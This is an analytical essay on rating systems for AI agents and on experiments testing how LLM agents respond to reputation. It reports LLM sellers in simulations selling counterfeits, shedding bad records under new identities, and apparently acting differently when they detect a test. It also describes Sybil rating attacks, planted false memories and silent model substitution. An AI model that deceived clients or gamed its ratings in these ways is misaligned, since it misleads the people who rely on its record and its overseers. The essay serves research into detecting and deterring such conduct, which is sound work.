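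TrustAgent sells scores that filter out suspicious ratings, so it benefits if the problem looks bad. Its count also conflicts with the earlier one by Xiong and colleagues. In May, no agent in that study had more than 1,552 ratings, so at least 121,000 of the ratings on Base belonged to agents other than the one that later dominated. Ratings can't disappear, yet TrustAgent's July figures leave only 93,200 for all other agents. Either one of the counts is wrong or they cover different things.

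The two studies disagree more about the share of coordinated ratings. In a random sample of 150 agents, TrustAgent's filter flagged 8.8 percent of ratings, compared with 92.6 percent in the earlier study by Xiong and colleagues. TrustAgent attributes the gap to weighting, since its sample describes the typical agent while the earlier figure mostly reflects a few agents with enormous numbers of ratings. But Xiong and colleagues also counted by agent, and they found flagged ratings on 96.2 percent of the rated agents on Base. The difference must therefore come largely from something else, most likely the filters. For example, if TrustAgent looks for shared funders only among the raters of a single agent, it will find few, because the typical agent has two ratings.

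By about 1 December 2026, Aspern, a company that sells data on AI agents, had read 911,582 ratings across several blockchains. Ten addresses had written 34 percent of them. Of the 236,802 agents with any ratings, 92 percent had exactly one rater. Better averaging can't make these agents' scores more reliable, because there is only one rater's opinion to average.

### Who should fix it?

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and incorporated the feedback into their paper. They still recommend that the standard itself fix the scale for each label, limit any one rater's influence and include a default filter against Sybil attacks, so that even a careless client would have a reasonable starting point.

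TrustAgent defends the original design, which keeps scoring separate from storage, because scoring requires judgement. This argument has some merit, since a filter that everyone uses gives attackers a single target and might wrongly exclude the same people everywhere. But leaving scoring to separate services works only if good ones exist and clients use them. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems for rating the raters had not yet appeared. A default filter that clients can replace seems better than leaving them unprotected by default.

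### Proof of payment

The simplest filter accepts a rating only from someone who has paid the agent. It would have excluded nearly every rating in the registry up to May. It also makes sabotage expensive, because a rival has to pay for a real job, with money it won't get back, before it can leave a bad rating.

An operator can still rate its own agent cheaply, because when it hires the agent it gets the money back, minus the marketplace's fee. In the earlier example, an operator needed 20 perfect ratings to raise an average from 80 to 90. If each rating required a $10 job and the marketplace kept 3 percent, the operator would pay itself $200 and lose only $6. Weighting ratings by the value of the job would make this more expensive. If the agent's honest ratings came from $10,000 of work, the operator would have to pay itself another $10,000 for the same increase, and would lose $300.

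The same person can be on both sides of a blockchain transaction, which some developers overlook. In the discussion thread for the standard, *ERC-8004*, the developer of AgentBond describes a score based on completed payments, deposits and disputes, and argues that nobody can fake it because every item is a blockchain transaction. Another developer in the thread describes an escrow service that holds the client's money and writes a rating only after settling the payment. This proves that money moved, but not that the two sides were independent.

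Requiring payment puts newcomers at a disadvantage if they offer free trials to attract their first clients, because those clients can't rate them. It also lets a competitor see who C's clients are and how much they spend, if C's ratings on a public ledger point to its payments. A custodian often holds the keys to a large company's money, and another participant in the thread points out that the custodian may then sign both the payment and the rating. In that case, if the company changes custodian, its history stays with the old custodian's key.

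*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes letting a client prove that it is entitled to leave a rating without revealing its address. A one-time code would prevent the client from using the same entitlement twice. But hiding the address also hides where its money came from, which makes it harder to detect clients funded from the same source.

OB-David worries that demanding proof could also drive away some of the few genuine participants. A softer rule would show ratings with and without proof separately, so clients could ignore the unproven ones when a lot of money is at stake.

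### Limiting each funder's influence

TrustAgent counts all of an agent's raters that share an original funder as one vote. Two hundred addresses funded from a single account would then have no more influence than one. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar cap and would extend the ban on self-rating to every address that shares the owner's funding.

Counting one vote per funder counters the cheapest form of manipulation, and genuine clients don't have to do anything. But it can also reduce many genuine clients to a single vote. Suppose 300 satisfied clients bought their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange, and each gives an agent 90. A rival then leaves four zeros from addresses it has funded through four different sources. The 300 clients count as one vote and the rival counts as four, so the agent's score falls to 18.

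Weighting each group by the square root of its size would be safer. The 300 clients would then have about 17 votes and the score would be 73. But a Sybil attacker with 300 addresses would also get about 17 votes. Either version also requires tracing the financial history of every rater. The method may work better in a monitoring service that flags unusual patterns for a person to check than as an automatic rule for removing ratings.

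### Deposits and entry fees

Xiong and colleagues also suggest that raters should have more to lose when their ratings have more influence, for example through a deposit that they forfeit if someone proves the rating false. But a liar gets the deposit back if nobody proves the rating false. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an operator with 1,000 fake raters and a $10 deposit for each would lose only $500 a year in interest. Genuine clients would also have to lock up $10 and risk a dispute to report a bad batch of invoices, and most would not bother.

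A non-refundable fee for new identities makes both Sybil attacks and whitewashing more expensive, whether or not anyone detects them. AgentValve charges new providers such a fee. The fee is a form of dues, but the money goes to someone instead of being lost through distrust. The right amount is hard to choose. Deterring the thief in the earlier example would take a fee of $9,500, but that would exclude a student with a good agent, and a swindler with savings could pay it more easily than an honest newcomer without any.

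Markets can also make bad records harder to leave behind. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* links an agent's identities on different blockchains to one main account. If the agent incurs a penalty on one blockchain, the penalty stays with the main account even after the operator removes the link, so the operator can't drop only the bad part of its record. The operator could still abandon the main account and open another, so the rule is less effective the cheaper new accounts are.

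### Verified operators

Checking who runs each agent is the most direct response to all three theorems. If every operator has one permanent identity, its agents share its record, it can't return under a new identity, and the marketplace can tell when an operator is rating its own agents. The marketplace should limit each operator to one identity but not to one agent, since a company may have good reasons to run hundreds of agents.

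Operators can be verified without making their names public. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an authority could issue each person a single permanent pseudonym for a market without learning which pseudonym belonged to whom. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a draft standard for checking registered agents, similarly allows a provider to prove that it carried out a check without revealing the underlying data. Both approaches depend on the issuer to limit how many credentials each operator gets, because an operator with ten credentials has ten identities. An issuer strict enough to enforce that limit also decides who can take part.

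Verification harms openness most, because a developer without a registered company or accepted documents may be unable to join, however good the agent is. Large operators can still get extra identities by setting up subsidiaries, though verification makes this more expensive. For work worth a few dollars, excluding such developers is probably a worse problem than fake ratings.

The invoice market is a better candidate for verification. Its clients are businesses that already have to identify themselves to banks and tax authorities, and they are about to give an agent access to their accounts. The marketplace could verify any operator whose agent approves payments and let unverified newcomers practise on old invoices. It could also verify clients who leave ratings, publish their ratings anonymously, and give each company one vote for each agent it has paid. Operators could still bribe real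 clients, but they could no longer create fake ones for a fraction of a cent each.

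## How do language-model agents behave when they are scored?

Economic theory assumes that whoever controls an agent weighs future business against the gain from cheating. A language model may not do this. It may overlook a chance to cheat or stay honest when it would gain from cheating, and it may react more to how its instructions describe a penalty than to the penalty itself. Researchers have therefore placed groups of language-model agents in simulated games and markets to see how reputations affect their behaviour.

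Experiments have produced conflicting results. In one, reputations raised the cooperation rate from 9 to 93 percent. In another, traders with a shared reputation score earned less than traders who could only exchange messages.

### Agents that can cut ties

The 93 percent comes from RepuNet, a system presented in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). (An MAS is a multi-agent system.) RepuNet has no scoring formula, so the language models make every judgement. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of how its partner behaved and another of how it behaved itself, and rates both. It can pass on praise or complaints to a third agent, which decides how much to believe them. Each agent also decides whether to keep a partner as a contact.

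The main test was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Defecting (not cooperating) therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the partner does. In a second scenario, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In a third, they invested money with a partner who could keep more than promised.

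There were 20 agents, all using GPT-4o mini. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little to the ratings. In the energy scenario, about 90 percent of it was praise, so it gave agents few warnings. Agents without RepuNet could also remember past events, so memory alone did not keep them cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet had a similar effect on two other models, raising cooperation from 10 to 95 percent with Qwen3 plus and from 25 to 95 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

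Ren and colleagues described half of the agents as altruistic and the other half as self-interested. These descriptions can't explain the result, because nearly all the agents defected without RepuNet. With RepuNet, even the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86 percent of the time, if all the agents played equally often.

The wording of the rating prompts is a bigger problem. RepuNet has agents rate themselves and one another on honesty, competence, and inclination to help and cooperate. Rating its own helpfulness gives an agent a strong hint about how to behave. Having agents rate only competence would show how much of the effect comes from that hint.

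The experiment also leaves open how much the freedom to cut ties contributed, since no version kept the ratings and took that freedom away.

### Strangers with a record

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired each agent with a random partner every round and showed it what that partner had done in its last three rounds. A second version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. For comparison, other agents played against the same partner throughout. After each round, there was an 80 percent chance of another. The researchers told each agent to earn as many points as it could for itself.

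The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. They played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a fund that benefits them all. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers are tempted to undercut each other. The table shows what share of the possible gain from full cooperation the agents achieved.

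| Game | No record | Partner's record | Partner's record and its partners' records | Same partner every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 41% | 36% | 77% |
| Public goods | 3% | 17% | 10% | 33% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 4% | 2% | 36% |
| Trust game | 9% | 67% | 43% | 89% |
| Average | 7% | 32% | 23% | 59% |

Reputation helped a great deal in the trust game but not at all in the traveller's dilemma. In every game, it worked less well than repeated play with the same partner. Mediators and contracts worked better than both on average. Agents achieved 70 percent of the possible gain when they could delegate their decision to a mediator with published rules, and 80 percent when they could sign contracts that attached payments to their choices.

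Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be a stable outcome under all these mechanisms, so the differences come from how the models played. Cooperation fell when the models could see the records of earlier partners, even though these should have helped by showing whether an agent had defected against an honest partner or a cheat. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, the models also cooperated less when records were longer, perhaps because they handle long histories badly.

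The oddest finding is that agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. As expected, they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models prefer newcomers to proven cooperators. All the agents started together, so partners lacked a record only in the first round. By the second round, many agents had met a defector and may have become more cautious with everyone. A fairer test would introduce newcomers halfway through. The result does show that good records weren't enough to keep cooperation at its starting level. Another model examined the agents' reasoning in the reputation games and found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 percent of cases, and no sign of agents returning a favour.

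CoopEval may understate what reputation can do in a marketplace. Its agents can punish a bad partner only by defecting, which harms their own record, whereas a client who distrusts one agent can hire another. The experiment also leaves out much of the benefit of selection. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned most, which raised the gain from repeated play from 59 to 99 percent. They could not do the same calculation for reputation, because its results depend on a whole mix of partners.

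### Traders who already know one another

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) compared a simulated marketplace where agents had a shared score with one where they could also change partners. The 18 agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, and each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it received of a good it needed. Each agent could trade with seven to nine neighbours, and could cheat by taking a neighbour's goods without sending its own.

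The simulation ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four attackers after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, all programmed to cheat every time. The table shows the average points earned per honest agent.

| Condition | First 50 rounds | Last 50 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Shared score and freedom to change neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
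| Automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Shared score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Agents probably learned little from the shared score that they didn't already know. In every condition, each agent remembered how often its partners had cheated and could read public warnings from others. The score also changed slowly, because it was a moving average that gave the past a weight of 0.9, and it started at the maximum of 1. A new attacker therefore looked as trustworthy as the best trader in the market, and had to cheat seven times before its score fell below a half.

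But this doesn't establish that the score did harm. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, and about a third of the shortfall arose in the first 50 rounds, before any attacker had arrived. Single runs can also be unpredictable. When they replaced the programmed attackers with language models instructed to sabotage the market, honest agents under the mediator earned 14 percent more, a larger difference than the 9 percent gap between the shared score and messages alone.

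Earnings rose 22 percent, from 1,105 to 1,352, when agents could change neighbours. This also compares single runs, but it fits the idea that a score is more useful when agents can act on it by leaving.

The mediator did best because, when both sides used it, it delivered both sets of goods or neither, so neither side could cheat. That works for a simple exchange, but a mediator in the invoice market could hold a client's payment and still have no way to check whether an agent had read the delivery notes. Contracts did much worse than in CoopEval, mainly because agents had to propose, review and sign one for each deal. Agents made 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they had only messages.

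Ng and Shen also looked for the best way to attack the mediator's market. Their most damaging attackers cited real trades and added invented motives, for example that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. Honest agents could check the trade but not the motive. The attackers also flooded the market with tempting offers. In the 50 rounds after the first attacker arrived, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. A marketplace could reduce the danger from invented motives by letting raters report only events that someone can check, such as a late batch or a wrong payment.

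### A market where cheating always pays

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin to test whether language models exploit the weaknesses of reputation without being told to. In each of five runs per condition, ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds.

Sellers chose whether to make high-quality goods for $4 each or low-quality ones for $2, and could advertise either kind as high quality. The price was fixed at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. High-quality goods were worth $12 to a buyer and low-quality ones $4.

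| Goods | Advertised as | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $6 | −$4 |

Buyers learned the true quality after paying and left a thumbs up or thumbs down. Everyone could see each seller's totals after a delay. From a set round onwards, a seller could also erase its record and re-enter the market under a new identity.

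Under these payoffs, a seller who cared only about profit would cheat every time, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale in every experiment, and they did, so a bad rating never cost a seller any money. With a budget of $18 a round, a seller could earn $54 by passing off nine low-quality goods as high quality, compared with $16 from four genuine ones.

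Reputation had no consequences in this experiment, so the results can't show that reputation fails to deter cheating. In Lei and colleagues' baseline runs, sellers sold only 46 counterfeits per run, or about one every two rounds for each seller. They may have held back because their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. GPT-4o may also have had some tendency to avoid cheating, or may have failed to work out the best strategy.

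### Planning to cheat and cheating

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers in every round of the markets that had only ratings. They described five weaknesses of reputation and asked each seller whether it would exploit them. The sellers did not remember the interviews afterwards.

| Situation | Sellers choosing to exploit it |
|---|---|
| The market is about to close | 100% |
| The seller has a bad record and can start again | 63% |
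| Buyers have no information about the seller yet | 43% |
| The seller can build a reputation by cutting prices | 23% |
| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16% |

The first result is weaker support than it appears for the theory that sellers cheat when they have no future business to lose, because the question's wording favoured that answer. It asked sellers to imagine that the market would close and delete their reputation, then to choose between switching to low quality to maximise profit and staying honest. The sellers' instructions were to maximise profit, so the first option matched what they had already been told to do.

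The question about starting again is even more leading, because it described every seller, including the honest ones, as having collected many bad reviews through fraud. The question about cutting prices counted willingness to offer discounts as a sign of manipulation, though many honest businesses offer discounts and sellers in this market couldn't set prices.

The sellers' actions are better evidence than the interviews. They re-entered the market about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller. This is far less often than the interviews suggest, but re-entry was not available in the early rounds, and a seller that re-entered apparently had to miss a round of sales because the instructions allowed only one action per round. The re-entries still show that language models will discard a bad record without a prompt from an interviewer.

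The evidence for cheating at the end is weaker. In the baseline runs, the ten sellers together made about 48 low-quality goods in the first round and only 10 to 13 in each later round, including those they advertised honestly. Their answers implied that they would all switch to low quality in the last round, but they made at least 13 high-quality goods in every round, including the last. Their written reasoning about counterfeits mentioned deception more in the last three rounds, so they may have noticed the opportunity to cheat without fully using it.

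### What warrants changed

A warrant is a stake attached to one claim. In TruthMarketTwin, a seller could attach a warrant to a product it advertised as high quality. A buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect $8 from the seller. Since a counterfeit earned $6, a seller that lost a challenge ended up with a net loss of $2.

The seller earns $4 from an honest sale and an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars from a sale with a false warrant, where *p* is the chance of a challenge. Honesty pays more if *p* is above one in four. In the invoice market, B could attach a warrant to the claim that it had compared every invoice with its delivery note. If skipping the notes saved $50 on a batch and clients caught this one time in ten, the warrant would have to be worth more than $500 to make skipping them unprofitable.

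Lei and colleagues compared markets with ratings alone to markets that also had warrants. The figures are averages per run.

| Outcome | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality goods sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality goods sold | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |

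Counterfeit sales fell by 69 percent, and both sides were better off. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers, which also found that warrants reduced cheating.

However, most of the financial gain came from extra production. If sellers had replaced the 32 missing counterfeits with genuine goods and made nothing extra, buyers would have gained about $254 and sellers would have lost $64. The other $455 of the buyers' gain, and all the increase in sellers' profit, came from extra high-quality goods. Sellers spent about 64 percent of their production budgets without warrants and 92 percent with them. Buyers bought everything in both markets, which counts against Lei and colleagues' suggestion that buyers responded to the warrants. More likely, sellers expected warranted goods to sell better, since their instructions warned that some goods might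 not sell.

It is also unclear why the warrants reduced cheating. The warrants were optional, and buyers were just as willing to buy goods without them. A seller could have left the warrant off its counterfeits and kept the full $6. Sellers did not learn from being punished either. Their reported profits equal the number of sales multiplied by the profit on each, with no penalties deducted. Either no buyer won a challenge, or the reported figures exclude penalties.

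The sellers may instead have reacted to the description of the warrant. The instructions in that market explained at length what would happen to a seller that made a false claim, while those in the other market mentioned no penalty for lying. This would fit *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, where a short note to merchants had more effect than the penalty. Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing the warrants but giving buyers no way to use them.

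In a real market, warrants could work for a better reason. If buyers refuse to pay for high quality without a warrant, honest sellers will offer one, because it costs them nothing when the claim is true. A cheat would then have to risk $8 or lose the sale. This works only if challenges are accurate, cheap and quick. In the simulation, the software always had access to the true quality, but errors in real invoice work can take months to surface.

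### Pressure on sellers

Lei and colleagues also posted messages to the sellers about financial trouble to see whether this would push them to cheat. The table shows the average number of counterfeits sold.

| Message | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Platform fees have gone up | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

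Warrants nearly eliminated counterfeits after two of the messages but made little difference after the news of a price war. Lei and colleagues say this is because a price war reduces the profit from honest sales. But prices in this market were fixed, so sellers made the same profit as before and were only told otherwise. Counterfeits in the price-war markets also varied by about seven from run to run, so a difference of 1.8 over five runs is very weak evidence either way. Sellers and buyers still earned more with warrants than without.

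More surprisingly, in markets with ratings alone, sellers cheated about 80 percent less than in the baseline with every message about financial trouble, a bigger drop than the warrants achieved. This may be because sellers could talk to each other in the markets with messages. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* is inconsistent about whether they could also do so in the baseline, so this explanation is hard to test.

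In the runs with interviews, sellers listed an average of 132 counterfeits, almost three times as many as in the baseline, although both sets of markets had ratings and no warrants. Because counterfeits ranged from 7 to 132 in similar markets, the fall from 46 to 14 is encouraging but not a reliable estimate of the effect of warrants.

### Would newer models cheat more?

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and CoopEval suggests that newer models would behave differently. With no record or other mechanism to encourage cooperation, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The newer models almost always defected, so ten sellers running on GPT-5.2 would probably come closer to the $54 strategy than the GPT-4o sellers did.

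Newer models also seem better at using rules that make cooperation worthwhile. With a mediator available, GPT-4o achieved 24 percent of the possible gain, compared with 76 to 87 percent for Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o identified the best choice and then picked at random to remain unpredictable.

This could mean that warrants in TruthMarketTwin would work better or worse with newer models, depending on the buyers. Shrewd sellers would leave warrants off their counterfeits if buyers bought everything. If the buyers were equally shrewd, they would refuse goods without warrants, and cheating would no longer be profitable. The newest models in CoopEval are about a year old, so CoopEval is only a rough guide to how current models would behave.

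### Why the experiments disagree

The four experiments gave agents very different opportunities to build, use and escape a reputation.

| Experiment | What agents could see | Choice of partners | Length | New identities | Effect of reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Their own ratings of others, and gossip | Could cut ties | Until cooperation settled | No | Cooperation rose from 9% to 93% in the prisoner's dilemma |
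| Tewolde and colleagues | Partner's last three rounds | None | 80% chance of another round | No | Gain rose from 7% to 32% |
| Ng and Shen | Shared score, own memory and messages | Fixed neighbours, but could refuse trades | 200 rounds | No | Earnings 9% lower than with messages only |
| Lei and colleagues | Total thumbs up and down, after a delay | Buyers could choose but bought everything | Ten rounds | Yes | No comparison without ratings |

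Whether agents can choose their partners seems to explain much of the disagreement. An agent with a bad reputation loses business only if others can go elsewhere. RepuNet let agents do so, and Ng and Shen's traders earned more once they could change neighbours. CoopEval's agents had to play with whoever they met. TruthMarketTwin's buyers could avoid bad sellers but had enough money that they didn't need to, so its sellers lost no business either.

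The experiments also differ in what they count as reputation. RepuNet worked almost as well without gossip, so its agents relied mainly on their own dealings with a small group of partners. That is closer to CoopEval's repeated play than to its reputation games. Repeated play achieved 77 percent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma. In a marketplace with thousands of agents, most clients will hire one they have never used, which makes CoopEval's weaker results from the reputation games more relevant, except that clients can choose whom to hire.

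The instructions also differed. RepuNet asked its agents to consider how helpful they were, while the other three experiments told agents to pursue their own gain. Running RepuNet's agents with CoopEval's instructions, with and without the freedom to cut ties, would help separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of that freedom.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub's experiment on expert services, also gave buyers less information than TruthMarketTwin, whose buyers learned the true quality of everything they bought. Reputation failed to stop some of the experts from overtreating their customers. A warrant would not easily solve this, because somebody would have to prove that a successful treatment had been unnecessary. The same problem arises in work such as legal or technical advice, where a client may never learn that a cheaper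 answer would have been enough.

The length of the game matters less than one might expect. Lei and colleagues' sellers knew that the tenth round was the last, yet they didn't all switch to low quality. In the prisoner's dilemma, CoopEval's agents cooperated slightly more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. The models don't seem to calculate the value of future business very carefully, so a marketplace can't assume that a longer relationship will make them more honest.

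Only TruthMarketTwin let agents escape a bad record, and its sellers used the option even though they apparently lost a round of sales by doing so. In the other three experiments, every agent had to keep its name. Open registries such as ERC-8004 don't require that, so RepuNet's high rate of cooperation might not hold in a market where a defector could return under a new name.

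## Can a reputation discipline an agent whose parts can be replaced?

Each agent in those experiments ran on the same model from start to finish. In a real market, an operator can change an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory while keeping its name and score. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes reputation unsuitable for governing language-model agents, however carefully anyone designs the score.

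### Eight conditions that agents break

They list eight conditions that reputation relies on and four features of language-model agents that break them. The table applies the conditions to B, the invoice agent whose operator is tempted to skip the delivery notes.

| Condition | What it would mean for B | Features that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The name "B" always refers to the same agent | Swappable parts, free copying |
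| Costly identity | B can't get a new name cheaply | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | B works next month much as it does now | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Repeated dealings | A returning client meets the same agent | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Informative behaviour | What clients have seen predicts what B will do | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
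| Memory | B remembers how clients responded | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Losing work changes how B behaves | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Social learning | B learns from what happens to other agents | Detachable memory, free copying |

An agent's parts include a base model, the software that directs it, its instructions, a memory store and its tools. Replacing any of these can change what the agent does without changing its name. The persona, or character the model plays, can change even if nobody alters the parts. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that therapy-style and philosophical conversations make models drift from their usual character about seven times as fast.

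An agent's memory can be separated from its model because using the model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set in training. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an agent's context describes its punishment for past misconduct. The agent may apologise and promise to do better, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. Stored notes last longer, but an operator can edit them and an attacker can plant false ones. Hu and colleagues cite one attack that succeeded 98.2 percent of the time.

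Excluding a single copy of an agent is pointless when copying is free, because the operator can start an identical one under another name. An outsider can also build an imitation of a trusted agent by studying its answers, then modify the imitation. Clients may trust it because it behaves like the original.

### When the model behind a name changes

Silent replacement is the easiest of these problems to observe. Suppose B's operator sends one invoice in ten to a cheaper model that gets 70 percent right, instead of the usual model's 95 percent. B's overall accuracy falls to 92.5 percent. A client that checks 20 invoices will find 1.5 errors on average instead of one, a difference too small to notice in a single batch.

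An agent's operator may not know that its model has been replaced. Many operators rent models from other companies through an API, which returns answers but does not show which model produced them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an earlier audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models because their output differed from what the advertised model should produce.

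A difference in output doesn't prove fraud. *AgentProv* points out that honest providers add their own instructions, so a test based on the model's writing can wrongly flag them. Its own test looks at which tools the model chooses, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tried. *KBF* (2026) compares which facts a suspect service and an official one get right and wrong. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself.

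*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a cheap audit of this kind, aimed at providers that replace only a share of the answers. It takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API charges and a few minutes of computing. A marketplace could run such audits on the services behind its agents. Auditing the agents themselves would be harder, because their instructions and tools also affect the answers.

### Objections and an alternative

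One objection is that reputation works on companies, even though they have no bodies or feelings either. Hu and colleagues reply that the consequences reach the people behind a company. Shareholders lose money, employees lose their jobs and executives can face prosecution. That seems right, but it also weakens their case against agent reputations, because the company that runs B has shareholders and employees too.

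Another objection is that clients can hold the operator responsible, which Hu and colleagues accept for today's ordinary services. They argue that operator responsibility stops working as agents delegate to other agents, because the person blamed may have understood and controlled very little of what happened. It fails completely for abandoned agents that are still running and for agents that pay for their own operation. They expect more agents to fall into these groups. If so, reputation will work less well over time, but that is no reason to give up on it where an operator can be held responsible.

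Better memory might let agents learn from sanctions. Hu and colleagues reply that an agent that keeps learning also keeps changing, so its old ratings become less informative. Operators could also still copy the agent or replace its parts. However, a scoring rule that gives recent results more weight can adjust to gradual learning much more easily than to an overnight replacement.

The proposed alternative is to constrain agents before they act and monitor them while they work. Configuration binding would tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory, so any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the score. Monitoring software would compare the agent's actions with a published specification and restrict or stop the agent if it deviated.

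Constraints, such as rejecting any approval unless the agent has opened the delivery note, prevent a known kind of harm better than a score does, because they work on the first job and don't depend on the agent caring about the future. But a client can't use them to find out which of several compliant agents reads handwriting best. Hu and colleagues' own proposal resets a reputation instead of abolishing it, so it still allows a record of how each configuration performs.

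### Four routes from a score to behaviour

A score can affect the service clients receive in four ways, and each relies on different conditions.

| Route | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent reads its score and acts differently | A model that responds to the score, and a score that appears in its context |
| The operator changes the agent | An operator with future business to lose |
| The developer retrains the model | Ratings that reach the developer and reward the right behaviour |
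| Consumers give the work to another agent | A record that predicts, and an alternative |

**The agent reads its score.** Hu and colleagues' point about memory matters most here, but the agent doesn't have to remember its score if the marketplace shows it before every job. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, the merchants made far fewer false claims after reading a short note about their falling rating, without being retrained.

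The agent must also treat the score as its own. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined agents whose assigned persona was no longer in their main instructions. Some kept working apparently as normal but, when asked who was speaking, said they were Claude, the underlying model. An agent in that state might treat B's score as somebody else's. The experiment covered only one family of models and did not test whether agents responded to scores.

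**The operator changes the agent.** This can happen even if B's weights are frozen. If B loses clients, its operator can restore the delivery-note check, and the operator has a memory and something to lose even if B has neither. This fails if the operator can cheaply abandon the name. Gatta and colleagues suggest that exclusion, legal liability and the cost of re-entry can create "economic identity persistence", meaning that misconduct stays expensive even when nobody can identify the culprit perfectly.

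Clients can move work to a better agent whether or not the current one fears sanctions. Suppose agent B's record shows a 95 percent success rate, but its operator may since have installed a model that succeeds 70 percent of the time. If newcomers average 80 percent, a client should still choose B unless the chance of a replacement is above 60 percent. The possibility of replacement makes the record less informative, but the record remains useful unless replacement is likely.

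The economics of brand names supports this. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms that buy and sell their names without customers noticing. Bad firms buy some of the good names, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy them. Yet *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) finds that a name's reputation and price still rise after a success and fall after a failure. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) shows that customers may keep trusting a name even when they see it change hands, and that competent firms can distinguish themselves by buying good names.

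The comparison is imperfect because the buyer of a name pays for it and so has some reason to protect it, while B's operator saves money by installing a cheaper model. The operator can also choose when to swap the model, so a chance of replacement that is 5 percent on an average day could be much higher on the day a $50,000 job arrives.

Hu and colleagues also warn that a model may behave well when it detects a test and badly otherwise, and they conclude that an agent's score is systematically misleading. This objection is stronger against certificates than against reputations, because a reputation can draw on ordinary paid jobs, where there is no test to detect. But it applies to reputations too if the agent can tell which clients will check its work.

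There is little direct evidence on how well agents' records predict their later work. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports a field study of 5,000 agents in which its rating criteria distinguished between agents. Scores have to differ to predict anything, but those differences may not last. A better test would compare each agent's score with its results on later jobs, separately for agents whose configuration had changed and those whose configuration had not.

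### What retraining might teach

Developers can also use ratings to train the next version of a model. This could change behaviour more permanently than a note in the context, but the model might learn to please its raters instead of serving clients.

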